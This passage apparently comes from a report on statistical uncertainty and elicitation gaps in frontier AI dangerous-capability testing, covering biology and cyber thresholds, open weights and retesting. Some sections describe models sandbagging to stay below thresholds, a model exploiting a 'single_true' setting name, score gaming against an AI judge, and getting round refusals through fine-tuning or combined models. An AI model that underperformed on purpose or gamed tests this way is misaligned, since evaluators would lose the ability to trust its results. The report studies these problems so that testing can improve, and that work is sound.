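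But the questions are not independent. OpenAI had scientists write up 52 procedures they had used themselves, with three questions about each. A model that understands a procedure will tend to get all three right, so the second and third questions add less information than the first. To allow for this, a statistician multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of questions in each group and r is how strongly results within a group correlate. With r at 0.5, the standard error rises to 5.7 points, and Astra's margin over the cutoff shrinks from three standard errors to 2.1. With r at 1, the test gives only as much information as 52 independent questions, so the standard error is 6.9 points and the margin is 1.7 standard errors.

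Scores also vary from run to run, because a model generates its words partly at random. How much it helps to repeat the test depends on where the uncertainty comes from, and real models fall between two extremes. At one extreme, a model has a 48% chance of solving each of the 156 questions, and averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 4.0 points to 1.3. At the other, the model always solves the same 48% of the questions and fails the rest. Ten runs then give ten identical scores, and the standard error stays at 4.0, because all the uncertainty comes from which questions the scientists happened to write.

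Astra's published score of 48.44% doesn't equal a whole number of questions out of 156, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, has also reported virology scores from ten runs.

### The cutoff has its own error

The 36.4% cutoff is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists' scores, so it depends mainly on the two or three scores near the top. Even if the 12 were a random sample of qualified scientists, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile, and then even the best score would be too low a cutoff. The range from the fifth-best score to the best would contain the true 80th percentile only about 86% of the time.

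If such scientists' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the cutoff has a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the basic error in Astra's score. Together with the clustered error of 5.7 points, this gives a combined standard error of about 7 points, so the 12-point margin is only 1.7 standard errors. An error in the cutoff leads to false alarms if the cutoff is too low or missed crossings if it is too high, and nobody can tell from the model's score which has happened.

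ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the one test for High that Astra did not pass, shows the same problem with a score below the cutoff. The test has 108 questions, and its cutoff of 54% comes from 19 scientists. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. The higher score is 8.6 points below the cutoff, with a standard error of 4.8 points that does not include error in the cutoff itself. If OpenAI had relied on this test alone, Astra would have been a near-miss model for High.

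How refusals are scored can matter more than any of this. Another test for High has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a cutoff of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, and refused or sidestepped another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get an upper bound on the model's knowledge, which raises the score to 90%. Random guesses on those 16 questions, which have four options each, would have added about four correct answers and raised the score to 70%. Astra needed ten of the 16 to reach the cutoff. That is plausible, since it answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, but the questions that prompt refusals may also be harder. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio left refused questions out of the calculation.

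### A shortfall that chance does not explain

Astra came closest to Critical on the capsid test, where its correlation was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of items. With 1,100 sequences, the standard error is 0.02, so the shortfall of 0.072 is more than three standard errors. Many capsid variants resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated sequences would. But the shortfall would still exceed two standard errors unless they carried only as much information as about 400 unrelated sequences.

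A fresh sample of sequences would therefore be unlikely to change the result, but a lower cutoff could. Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol all fail at 0.600 and would all have passed at 0.500. OpenAI supports the 0.600 cutoff with expert guidance but doesn't cite an experiment showing that real design work becomes easier at that score. For comparison, it reports that a simple method using ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the cutoff.

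Random error in the laboratory measurements may also limit how well any model can score, because a model can't predict it. If two repeats of the capsid measurements had a correlation of 0.5, a perfect model would score about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.36, it would score 0.60, exactly at the cutoff. The near-identical scores of the three OpenAI models would fit such a ceiling, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the newer models are no better at this task. Repeat measurements of the same capsids would help to decide between these explanations.

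The other three tests have larger shortfalls and smaller samples. The SHP2 dataset has 411 mutations, and the model is given results for about half. With about 200 left to predict, the standard error is roughly 0.05, a quarter of Astra's shortfall. The coronavirus test covers three viruses and 35 receptors, for at most 105 pairings. Pairings for the same virus have a lot in common, so a formula that treated them as independent would make the score look much more precise than it is.

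The phage result also comes from a single experimental system. If the score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to each mutation that appeared, the cutoff corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 12,000 per mutation, and the helpful-only version of Astra's score corresponds to about 1 in 290,000. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did better than either version of Astra, although Astra is stronger in most other respects.

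### Whether the task stands for the threat

OpenAI acknowledges that these tasks differ from the dangerous work they are meant to represent. It says the phage test isn't directly relevant to threats because the viruses infect bacteria, not people. The coronavirus test uses existing viral proteins with no new mutations, on particles that cannot reproduce. OpenAI defends the SHP2 test by arguing that predicting the effects of single changes is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does it badly probably has limited Critical abilities.

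This is Karnofsky's reasoning about easier tasks, and it holds only if the easier task is a necessary part of the harder one. An expert who wants to know how a mutation affects a protein could run specialised software or test it in the laboratory, and use the AI model to plan the work, write the code and interpret the results. A model could fail the SHP2 test and still greatly help that expert. Low scores are evidence that a model is below Critical only to the extent that an attacker needs this kind of prediction and can't get it elsewhere.

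SecureBio's own tests of Astra give some reason to doubt that the four scores capture the change between models. When SecureBio asked models to reproduce biological AI tools from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within its limits on time and computation. These tasks are projects with many steps, which arguably makes them closer to "the full engineering cycle" than ranking capsids is. The results show clear progress between two models that tied on the capsid test, though they don't show that Astra reached Critical, and Astra scored about six points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

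The four tests with cutoffs also leave out some of the obstacles OpenAI wants to monitor for Critical. They cover only design, not creative ideas, practical laboratory and operational help, or laboratory automation. OpenAI defined the obstacles with help from a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts.

OpenAI had begun to fill these gaps by November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests of whether Astra's successor could invent new computational methods and run a simulated laboratory. In another test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. If OpenAI marked each answer right or wrong, a model scoring 50% would have a standard error of 11 points. Unpublished experiments are hard to find, so better proxies may have larger standard errors.

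OpenAI again rated the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, thinks the model probably doesn't deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident of this.

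Developers sometimes conclude that a model is below a threshold without running the tests for it. OpenAI did not give GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest model of that generation, the tests for Critical, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and says it is usually sufficient for models well behind the frontier. It also warns that models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow, dangerous skill. The phage results are a small example, since a model's rank on one biology test did not carry over to another. The shortcut seems reasonable for a model as far behind as Luna, but it would be much riskier for one just below the threshold.

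### Tests that wear out or break

A test becomes saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI believes two of the three tests on which Astra passed the cutoff for High may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. In cybersecurity, where it rates Astra as Critical, it has already retired the tests it used for High. Anthropic's quick biology tests had also become saturated. Once a test is saturated, a developer has to find a harder one or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

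Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's answers, or something close to them, during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another published flaw, and succeeded with that. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the score. It built a newer version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's success rate on that version was 31.5%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ExploitBench gives credit for a model's best work across five attempts. Contamination mostly causes false alarms, but faults in a test's questions or grading can cause evaluators to miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

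OpenAI dropped OPQA, a test of research questions, after a review found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. If a tenth of a test's questions were unsolvable and the cutoff were 80%, a model would have to solve about 89% of the solvable questions to pass, a stricter requirement than the developer intended. Errors in automatic grading can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity test, was not accurate enough at tracing flaws to their source, and replaced it with a method that audits the model's work.

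Two biology tests that OpenAI retired in September show how a test can fail in ways that no standard error would reveal. In one, on protein binding, the model received five candidate proteins and wasn't told that only one bound to the target. The cutoff was 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that there was exactly one correct answer because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". Knowing this raises a model's chance of guessing correctly from about 3%, if it would otherwise pick any combination of the five at random, to 20%, which is two-thirds of the cutoff.

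Astra scored 0.0% on that test, as did a helpful-only version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Random guessing would have scored above zero, and Astra is unlikely to know less biochemistry than its predecessor, so its score does not simply reflect its ability to recognise a good binder.

In the other retired test, Astra designed DNA sequences to attract proteins that switch genes on and off, competing against a free program called Ledidi. Astra won 11% of the 550 tasks. The standard error is 1.3 points, or almost 10 if results on the 50 tasks for each of the 11 proteins are perfectly correlated. The cutoff was 90%, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap. OpenAI retired the test anyway, because an AI model judged the designs and nobody checked them in a laboratory. A model could raise its score by learning the judging model's mistakes.

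### The self-improvement verdict

OpenAI also concluded that Astra had not reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It used five tests, but in its discussion it compares a score with a cutoff for only one, the debugging test on which Astra fixed 32 of 41 faults. The other four cover making code run faster on OpenAI's own chips, training a small language model quickly, improving an existing model within five hours, and solving 72 machine-learning problems.

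With so few tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points, and the 95% range runs from about 65% to 91%. The text of the system card doesn't state the cutoff. Astra would have needed to fix one more fault to pass a cutoff of 80%, or five more to pass one of 90%. OpenAI also had other reasons for its verdict. For example, it doesn't regard the small-scale training test as evidence that Astra could design and run training at the frontier.

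The score also combines different skills. In six of the tasks, the model gets no hint of what to look for and must find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI's researchers had come across. If these are among the 41, as seems likely from the score, Astra could have fixed from 26 to 32 of the 35 ordinary faults (74% to 91%), depending on how many of the six it solved. Knowing the exact number would help in judging a near miss, because debugging and auditing speed up research in different ways.

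The September verdict applied to OpenAI's leading model for only eleven weeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it High for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below High. Astra may be more capable than the earlier model, so its rating doesn't show that the September verdict was wrong.

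### Trials with people

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices is to give some of them access to it and compare their results with those of a group without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a trial for biological risk, in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack. This kind of trial doesn't depend on a theory about which step is the bottleneck, and it captures the mistakes people make when they follow good advice.

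Its weakness is the number of people it needs. The standard error of a difference between two groups is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. Imagine a trial with 50 novices in each group, in which 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it. The standard error is 8.6 points, so the 95% range for the model's effect runs from about −7 to +27 points. The model might be useless, or it might more than double a novice's chances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point effect, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group.

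This problem is worse when few participants succeed. If the model doubled the success rate from 2% to 4%, which could matter a great deal for a catastrophic weapon, the study would need more than 1,100 people in each group to detect the increase. A developer can rerun a written test overnight, but a study like this requires supervision, laboratory space and weeks of each participant's time.

Developers seldom have time to run a trial with novices before a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was enough time for written tests and automated tasks, but not for recruiting and training hundreds of novices. A trial that started on the day of the release would have had 75 days before Astra's successor replaced it. Anthropic had the same problem with the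 laboratory trial it supported.

A late result can still be useful, mainly if it is positive. If novices clearly did better with an older model, a stronger successor with the same safeguards will probably help them at least as much. If the trial found no clear benefit, the range of plausible effects may still include a large benefit, and the next model may provide one even if the old model did not.

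## What testers fail to draw out, and what users add after release

A trial with enough novices can measure a model's effect precisely, but only for the model as the testers set it up. An attacker may write better prompts, add better tools or pay for more computing time. The elicitation gap is the capability that testers miss as a result.

Suppose a model scores S in a test, someone with resources B could get a score of S(B) out of it, and the cutoff is c. The gap is then S(B) − S, and testers miss a crossing whenever

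S < c ≤ S(B).

A model that scores 55 in testing against a cutoff of 60 isn't safe if an attacker could get it to 65. The gap between those two scores depends on whose resources testers assume. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that testers look for the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out".

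### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Improving the prompt is the easiest way to get more out of a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compared ways for an attacker to spend a fixed amount of computation on a hacking agent, a language model that runs commands by itself. It tested the agent on InterCode CTF, a set of practice challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Refining the prompt over several rounds had the most potential, and could beat running the same prompt many times. A small amount of computation was enough for a substantial improvement, especially where nothing carried over from one attempt to the next. Testers who only repeat one prompt may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by refining it.

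How much a tool adds depends on the domain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave a web browser to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. In biology, they attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to training that stopped the model from refusing. In hacking challenges, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Scaffolding, the code around a model that plans or chooses among its suggestions, did little for hacking either. Having the model propose several next steps and pick the best raised its score by no more than four points.

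Attackers can also try again after a failure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). But ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate precisely. The result is consistent with any true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so an attacker might need anywhere from four to about 900 runs for the same 90% chance.

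Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, let six models resubmit their answers up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a user without the answer key, because the study counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, and that user wouldn't know which one to trust. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an exploit worked, but checking an answer in biology may take weeks of laboratory work.

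Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. They consider that feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but think it would likely deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

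### Computing time

McFadyen and colleagues also varied how many tokens a model could use on each task. Anthropic and OpenAI released the six models between May 2025 and March 2026. The table compares the token budgets evaluators usually allow with the larger ones in the study.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
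| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and it varied widely between models. Evaluators already use large budgets for the two software tests, which leaves less to gain. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. Similarly, OpenAI ran gpt-oss many times on a multiple-choice biology test and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the score.

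Hacking looks different. AISI had run ten models on 71 hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. The researchers measured this from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score and g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model counted as still improving if g was at least 1. A model that went from 60% to 60.5% over the last doubling of tokens would have a g of 1.7 and meet that criterion. The result therefore means that the testers hadn't found the ceiling, but it doesn't imply that much higher scores were within reach.

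Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. This makes it less reliable to clear a new model just because it scores no higher than an older one. The two might tie on a small budget even if the new model could be well ahead on a large one.

### Refusals and helpful-only models

When a model refuses dangerous requests, its test score reflects its willingness as well as its ability. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards refused every request, while a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%. A tester with access only to the public version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to evade these checks.

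A model's refusal rate can also change while its ability stays the same. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, the first version SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests on this test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, again with the classifiers off.

Testers can avoid refusals by using helpful-only models. To make one, a developer can keep a copy that never had refusal training, or take the finished model and reward it for complying with dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues used the second method on gpt-oss, and refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. Testing such a model shows roughly what capabilities an attacker would have after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. It also avoids circular reasoning. Developers use thresholds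 to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a low score caused by the safeguards can't show that the model needs none.

Helpful-only versions don't always score higher than ordinary ones. Astra's did worse on the SHP2 protein test, so testers should run both versions and use the more worrying result. Outside testers also depend on the developer to supply a helpful-only version. For their comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

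### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and teach it new skills. Wallace and colleagues tried both on gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps a few million dollars for computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on biology questions and on laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes.

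The effect varied by test. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. On finding errors in protocols, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts' 54%, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

They trained another copy on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

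A verdict that a model falls just below a threshold is therefore less reliable if it rests on refusals or missing tools, because an attacker can remove the refusals or add the tools fairly cheaply. It is more reliable if the model lacks general ability. Even so, the study doesn't establish an upper limit on what an attacker could add. The researchers had little training data on some skills and used simple scaffolds, and they note that further training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more.

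### How much elicitation the policies require

Anthropic's original policy set elicitation at 1% of compute. If that means training compute, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP gets 10²⁴ FLOP of elicitation, about 30% of DeepSeek-V3's main training run. On the same chips, this would take about 850,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at $2 an hour, which is close to the budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. The amount of elicitation should depend on the attacker's budget, but the rule ties it to the size of the developer's training run. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule allows only about $17,000 of elicitation, a hundredth of what an attacker with $1.7 million could spend.

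In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the figure and a sixfold safety buffer because new research kept making specific methods outdated. It instead required testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. In the July 2026 version of the policy, which is looser still, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and no longer describes its recommendations in terms of prescribed tests.

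Google seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, so that it also assesses the systems that developers and users will probably build from the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must at least match both the realistic elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario and the tools and scaffolding that signatories expect in ordinary use.

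All of these rules leave the developer to decide what kind of attacker to assume. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to estimate how much an adversary would invest and which techniques it could obtain, but a developer that wants a low score can assume an adversary with little money or skill. Outsiders could check more easily if developers followed McFadyen and colleagues' advice to publish scores across a range of computing budgets, because readers could then decide which budget to worry about.

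### The same model a year later

A model's score can also go out of date even if its weights don't change. Suppose a model scores 52% with 1 million tokens per task, and the cutoff is 60%. If using ten times as many tokens raises its score as much as it raised the average model's on FrontierMath, it will score 63.7% with 10 million tokens. At release, the larger run may cost more than most attackers would pay. Once the price per token falls to a tenth, the larger run will cost what the smaller one did at release, so the same money will be enough to put the model over the cutoff.

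The price of a given level of ability can fall that fast. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. This compares two models, so it shows how much cheaper the ability became, not how much the price of Opus 4.5 fell.

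Users also invent new techniques. The Frontier Model Forum observes that prompting methods and tools often improve rapidly after a release, so users may later draw out abilities that nobody could at launch, sometimes within months. It suggests that developers allow a margin for these improvements or treat their test results as valid for a limited time.

If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the classifiers, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer also controls who may fine-tune the model.

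### Open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Users can copy, modify and run the model where the developer can't see it, so an assessment that puts an open model just below a threshold has to stay valid even when users apply techniques that don't exist yet.

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 by comparing fine-tuned versions of it with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, did worse on the others, and roughly matched it on SecureBio's tests. If the most dangerous version OpenAI could make was roughly as capable as a model below High, the released version should be below High too. This argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and OpenAI hadn't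 put o3 through the same fine-tuning.

OpenAI also argued from marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. Other open models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after five releases the best open model scores 15 points higher, and no single release appears to have crossed the threshold. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well.

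Open models have improved a great deal since then. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the closed frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and that by mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. In 2026 Kimi K3 completed AISI's network once in ten attempts. The networks differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but Kimi K3 clearly did something its predecessors had not come close to doing. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July.

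Refusal training gives open models little protection. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models, but noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because an attacker often needs much more fine-tuning to teach it to the model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering worked on protein models without much harm to their other abilities, but its effects didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. OpenAI had also halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, with no substantial effect on its biology scores.

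*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for open models that are more capable than the best closed models. An open model a few months behind the best closed models could fall outside that tier and still be just below a threshold. Governments don't currently fill this gap. The voluntary US testing framework did not cover open models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

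### Several models together

Developers usually assess one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. If two models each solve five of ten tasks, together they solve anywhere from five to ten, depending on how much their successes overlap. Two models that fall just below a threshold but have different strengths could therefore do more together than either can alone.

In April 2026, the security researcher Lebovic ran the open models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.1 on ten simulated break-ins and took the better result for each (*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*). Together they matched Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger closed model. The pair had twice as many attempts and tokens as Opus 4.7, so some of the gain may come from trying again. Lebovic considers the comparison fair because a full run of V4-Pro cost $3.57 and one of Opus 4.7 cost $129.24.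 Comparing the pair with two runs of V4-Pro would have shown how much of the gain came from the second model's different approach.

Combining models can also get around refusals. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a weak model break a harmful task into parts. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult parts, which looked harmless by themselves, and the weak model did the easy but plainly malicious parts. The strong model never received a request it should have refused. Testing a helpful-only version of the strong model would reveal its ability, but testing its safeguards would overstate their effectiveness.

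Different kinds of models can also complement each other. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general coding agents are making it easier to adapt specialised biology models, a task that used to take time and experience in computational biology. An assessor who looks only at the biology model might still count the difficulty of adapting it as a protection, and one who looks only at the coding agent might never consider biology models.

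Nobody can test every combination, but a developer can at least test its new model alongside the best existing open models and specialised tools. It can't test the model with ones that come out later, so the developer of each new model would have to check what that model adds to older ones. An open model judged safe in 2025 might need to be reassessed because of a model that a different company released in 2026.

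### When to test again

Policies require developers to reassess a model after a set time, a set increase in computation or a change in capability. From October 2024, Anthropic used the first two. It planned a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams run tests frequently when they should have been improving the tests.

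The compute trigger and the calendar trigger came due at about the same rate. If training computation grows four- to five-fold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes six to seven months. The compute trigger mattered mainly for developers that scaled up faster than this trend, while the calendar trigger mattered mainly for those that improved their models without much new pre-training.

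Google uses capability to decide when to repeat a full assessment. After each round of further training, it compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using general benchmarks, the model's size and origin, and sometimes a quick set of its dangerous-capability tests. This avoids repeating weeks of work for a trivial update. But general benchmarks can miss progress in a narrow skill, and only a new version of the model triggers the comparison. If outsiders build a much better scaffold for the old version, Google has to notice through its monitoring after release.

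The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* defines change more broadly and tells developers to retest the affected parts when they alter the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A company that gives a chatbot access to a command line would have to test it again even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Only scheduled reassessment reliably catches changes outside the company. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly available models, including those it hasn't changed. Its policy lists the evidence a report must contain but sets no maximum age for test results. The Code of Practice likewise requires an updated report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions. It would make sense to reassess a near-miss model at whichever trigger comes first, and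 also when someone publishes a technique that works well on similar models. If the model's weights are open, testers can still warn defenders about what a later test finds, but the developer can no longer add safeguards to the copies people already have.

### Attackers who may not exist

Critics of maximal elicitation object that it assumes an attacker no one has yet seen. Someone with millions of dollars, a reinforcement learning team and expert biologists may have easier ways to do harm than fine-tuning a chatbot. Wallace and colleagues concede that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, although the High threshold in biology is about novices. Maximal elicitation also has no natural stopping point, so testers who try hard enough will push almost any model near a threshold over it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges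 that some further way to improve a model's score will always exist, and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

The objection is weaker for open models, because only one person has to do the work. Others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and a novice can download one without knowing how it was made. Everyone else can then use what the best fine-tuner produces. People can also share jailbreaks for closed models, but the developer can block them. Attackers may not need millions of dollars either, since small budgets were enough for substantial gains on InterCode CTF.

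The critics have a better case when the model is closed and well monitored. A developer that treats such a model as over a threshold because a million-dollar testing effort pushed it over may be responding to a false alarm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers profile the likely attackers before a release, which would at least make their assumptions about those attackers explicit.

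Maximal elicitation is most informative when the model still falls below the cutoff. If a skilled team with a large budget can't get a model over it, weaker attackers probably can't either, so the developer doesn't have to work out which attackers exist. If the team succeeds, the developer has to judge how much of that effort a real attacker would make. Testers can help by recording what each improvement cost. A model that crosses the cutoff after $500 of extra computing time calls for a different response from one that needs $5 million and a team of specialists.

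## Models and developers that underperform on purpose

Testers can usually get more out of a model by adding a tool, improving the prompt or allowing more computing time. This extra effort may achieve much less when the model or its developer is holding back. A model may underperform because someone told or trained it to, or because it infers that a high score will lead to consequences such as retraining or a delayed release. Even if the model does its best, the developer may test it half-heartedly because a low score is convenient.

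Developers can also cause underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a shallow attempt to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge may only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing may likewise remove open refusals but not hidden underperformance. Developers often make helpful-only models this way, so a low score from one doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

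### An error that points one way

Chance raises a score about as often as it lowers it, but sandbagging only lowers it. If a model could earn T points and withholds h, its score is

S = T − h + e,

where e is random error. With n questions, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but h stays the same.

Suppose the cutoff is 60, and a model that could score 66 deliberately scores 8 points lower, averaging 58. On a test with 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the model has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the cutoff by luck. On a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 points and the chance is about 1 in 40,000, so the longer test makes the testers more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model's capability is below the cutoff.

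The incentive to underperform is probably strongest near the threshold. If the threshold is a score of 60, a model that could score only 30 gains nothing by sandbagging. A model that could score 95 would have to drop more than 35 points, which would look odd beside its predecessors' scores and its own results on other tests, while a model that could score 62 would have to drop only a little over two. So if sandbagging happens at all, some of the models that appear to fall just short are likely to have capabilities above the threshold. Developers have a similar incentive. A developer can stop testing if its model scores 58, but has a reason to go back and look for faulty questions if it scores 61.

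A low score can be deliberate, but apart from contamination and lucky guesses, a model can't do well on a task that is beyond it. One sound result above the cutoff should therefore outweigh several below it.

### Underperformance with and without instructions

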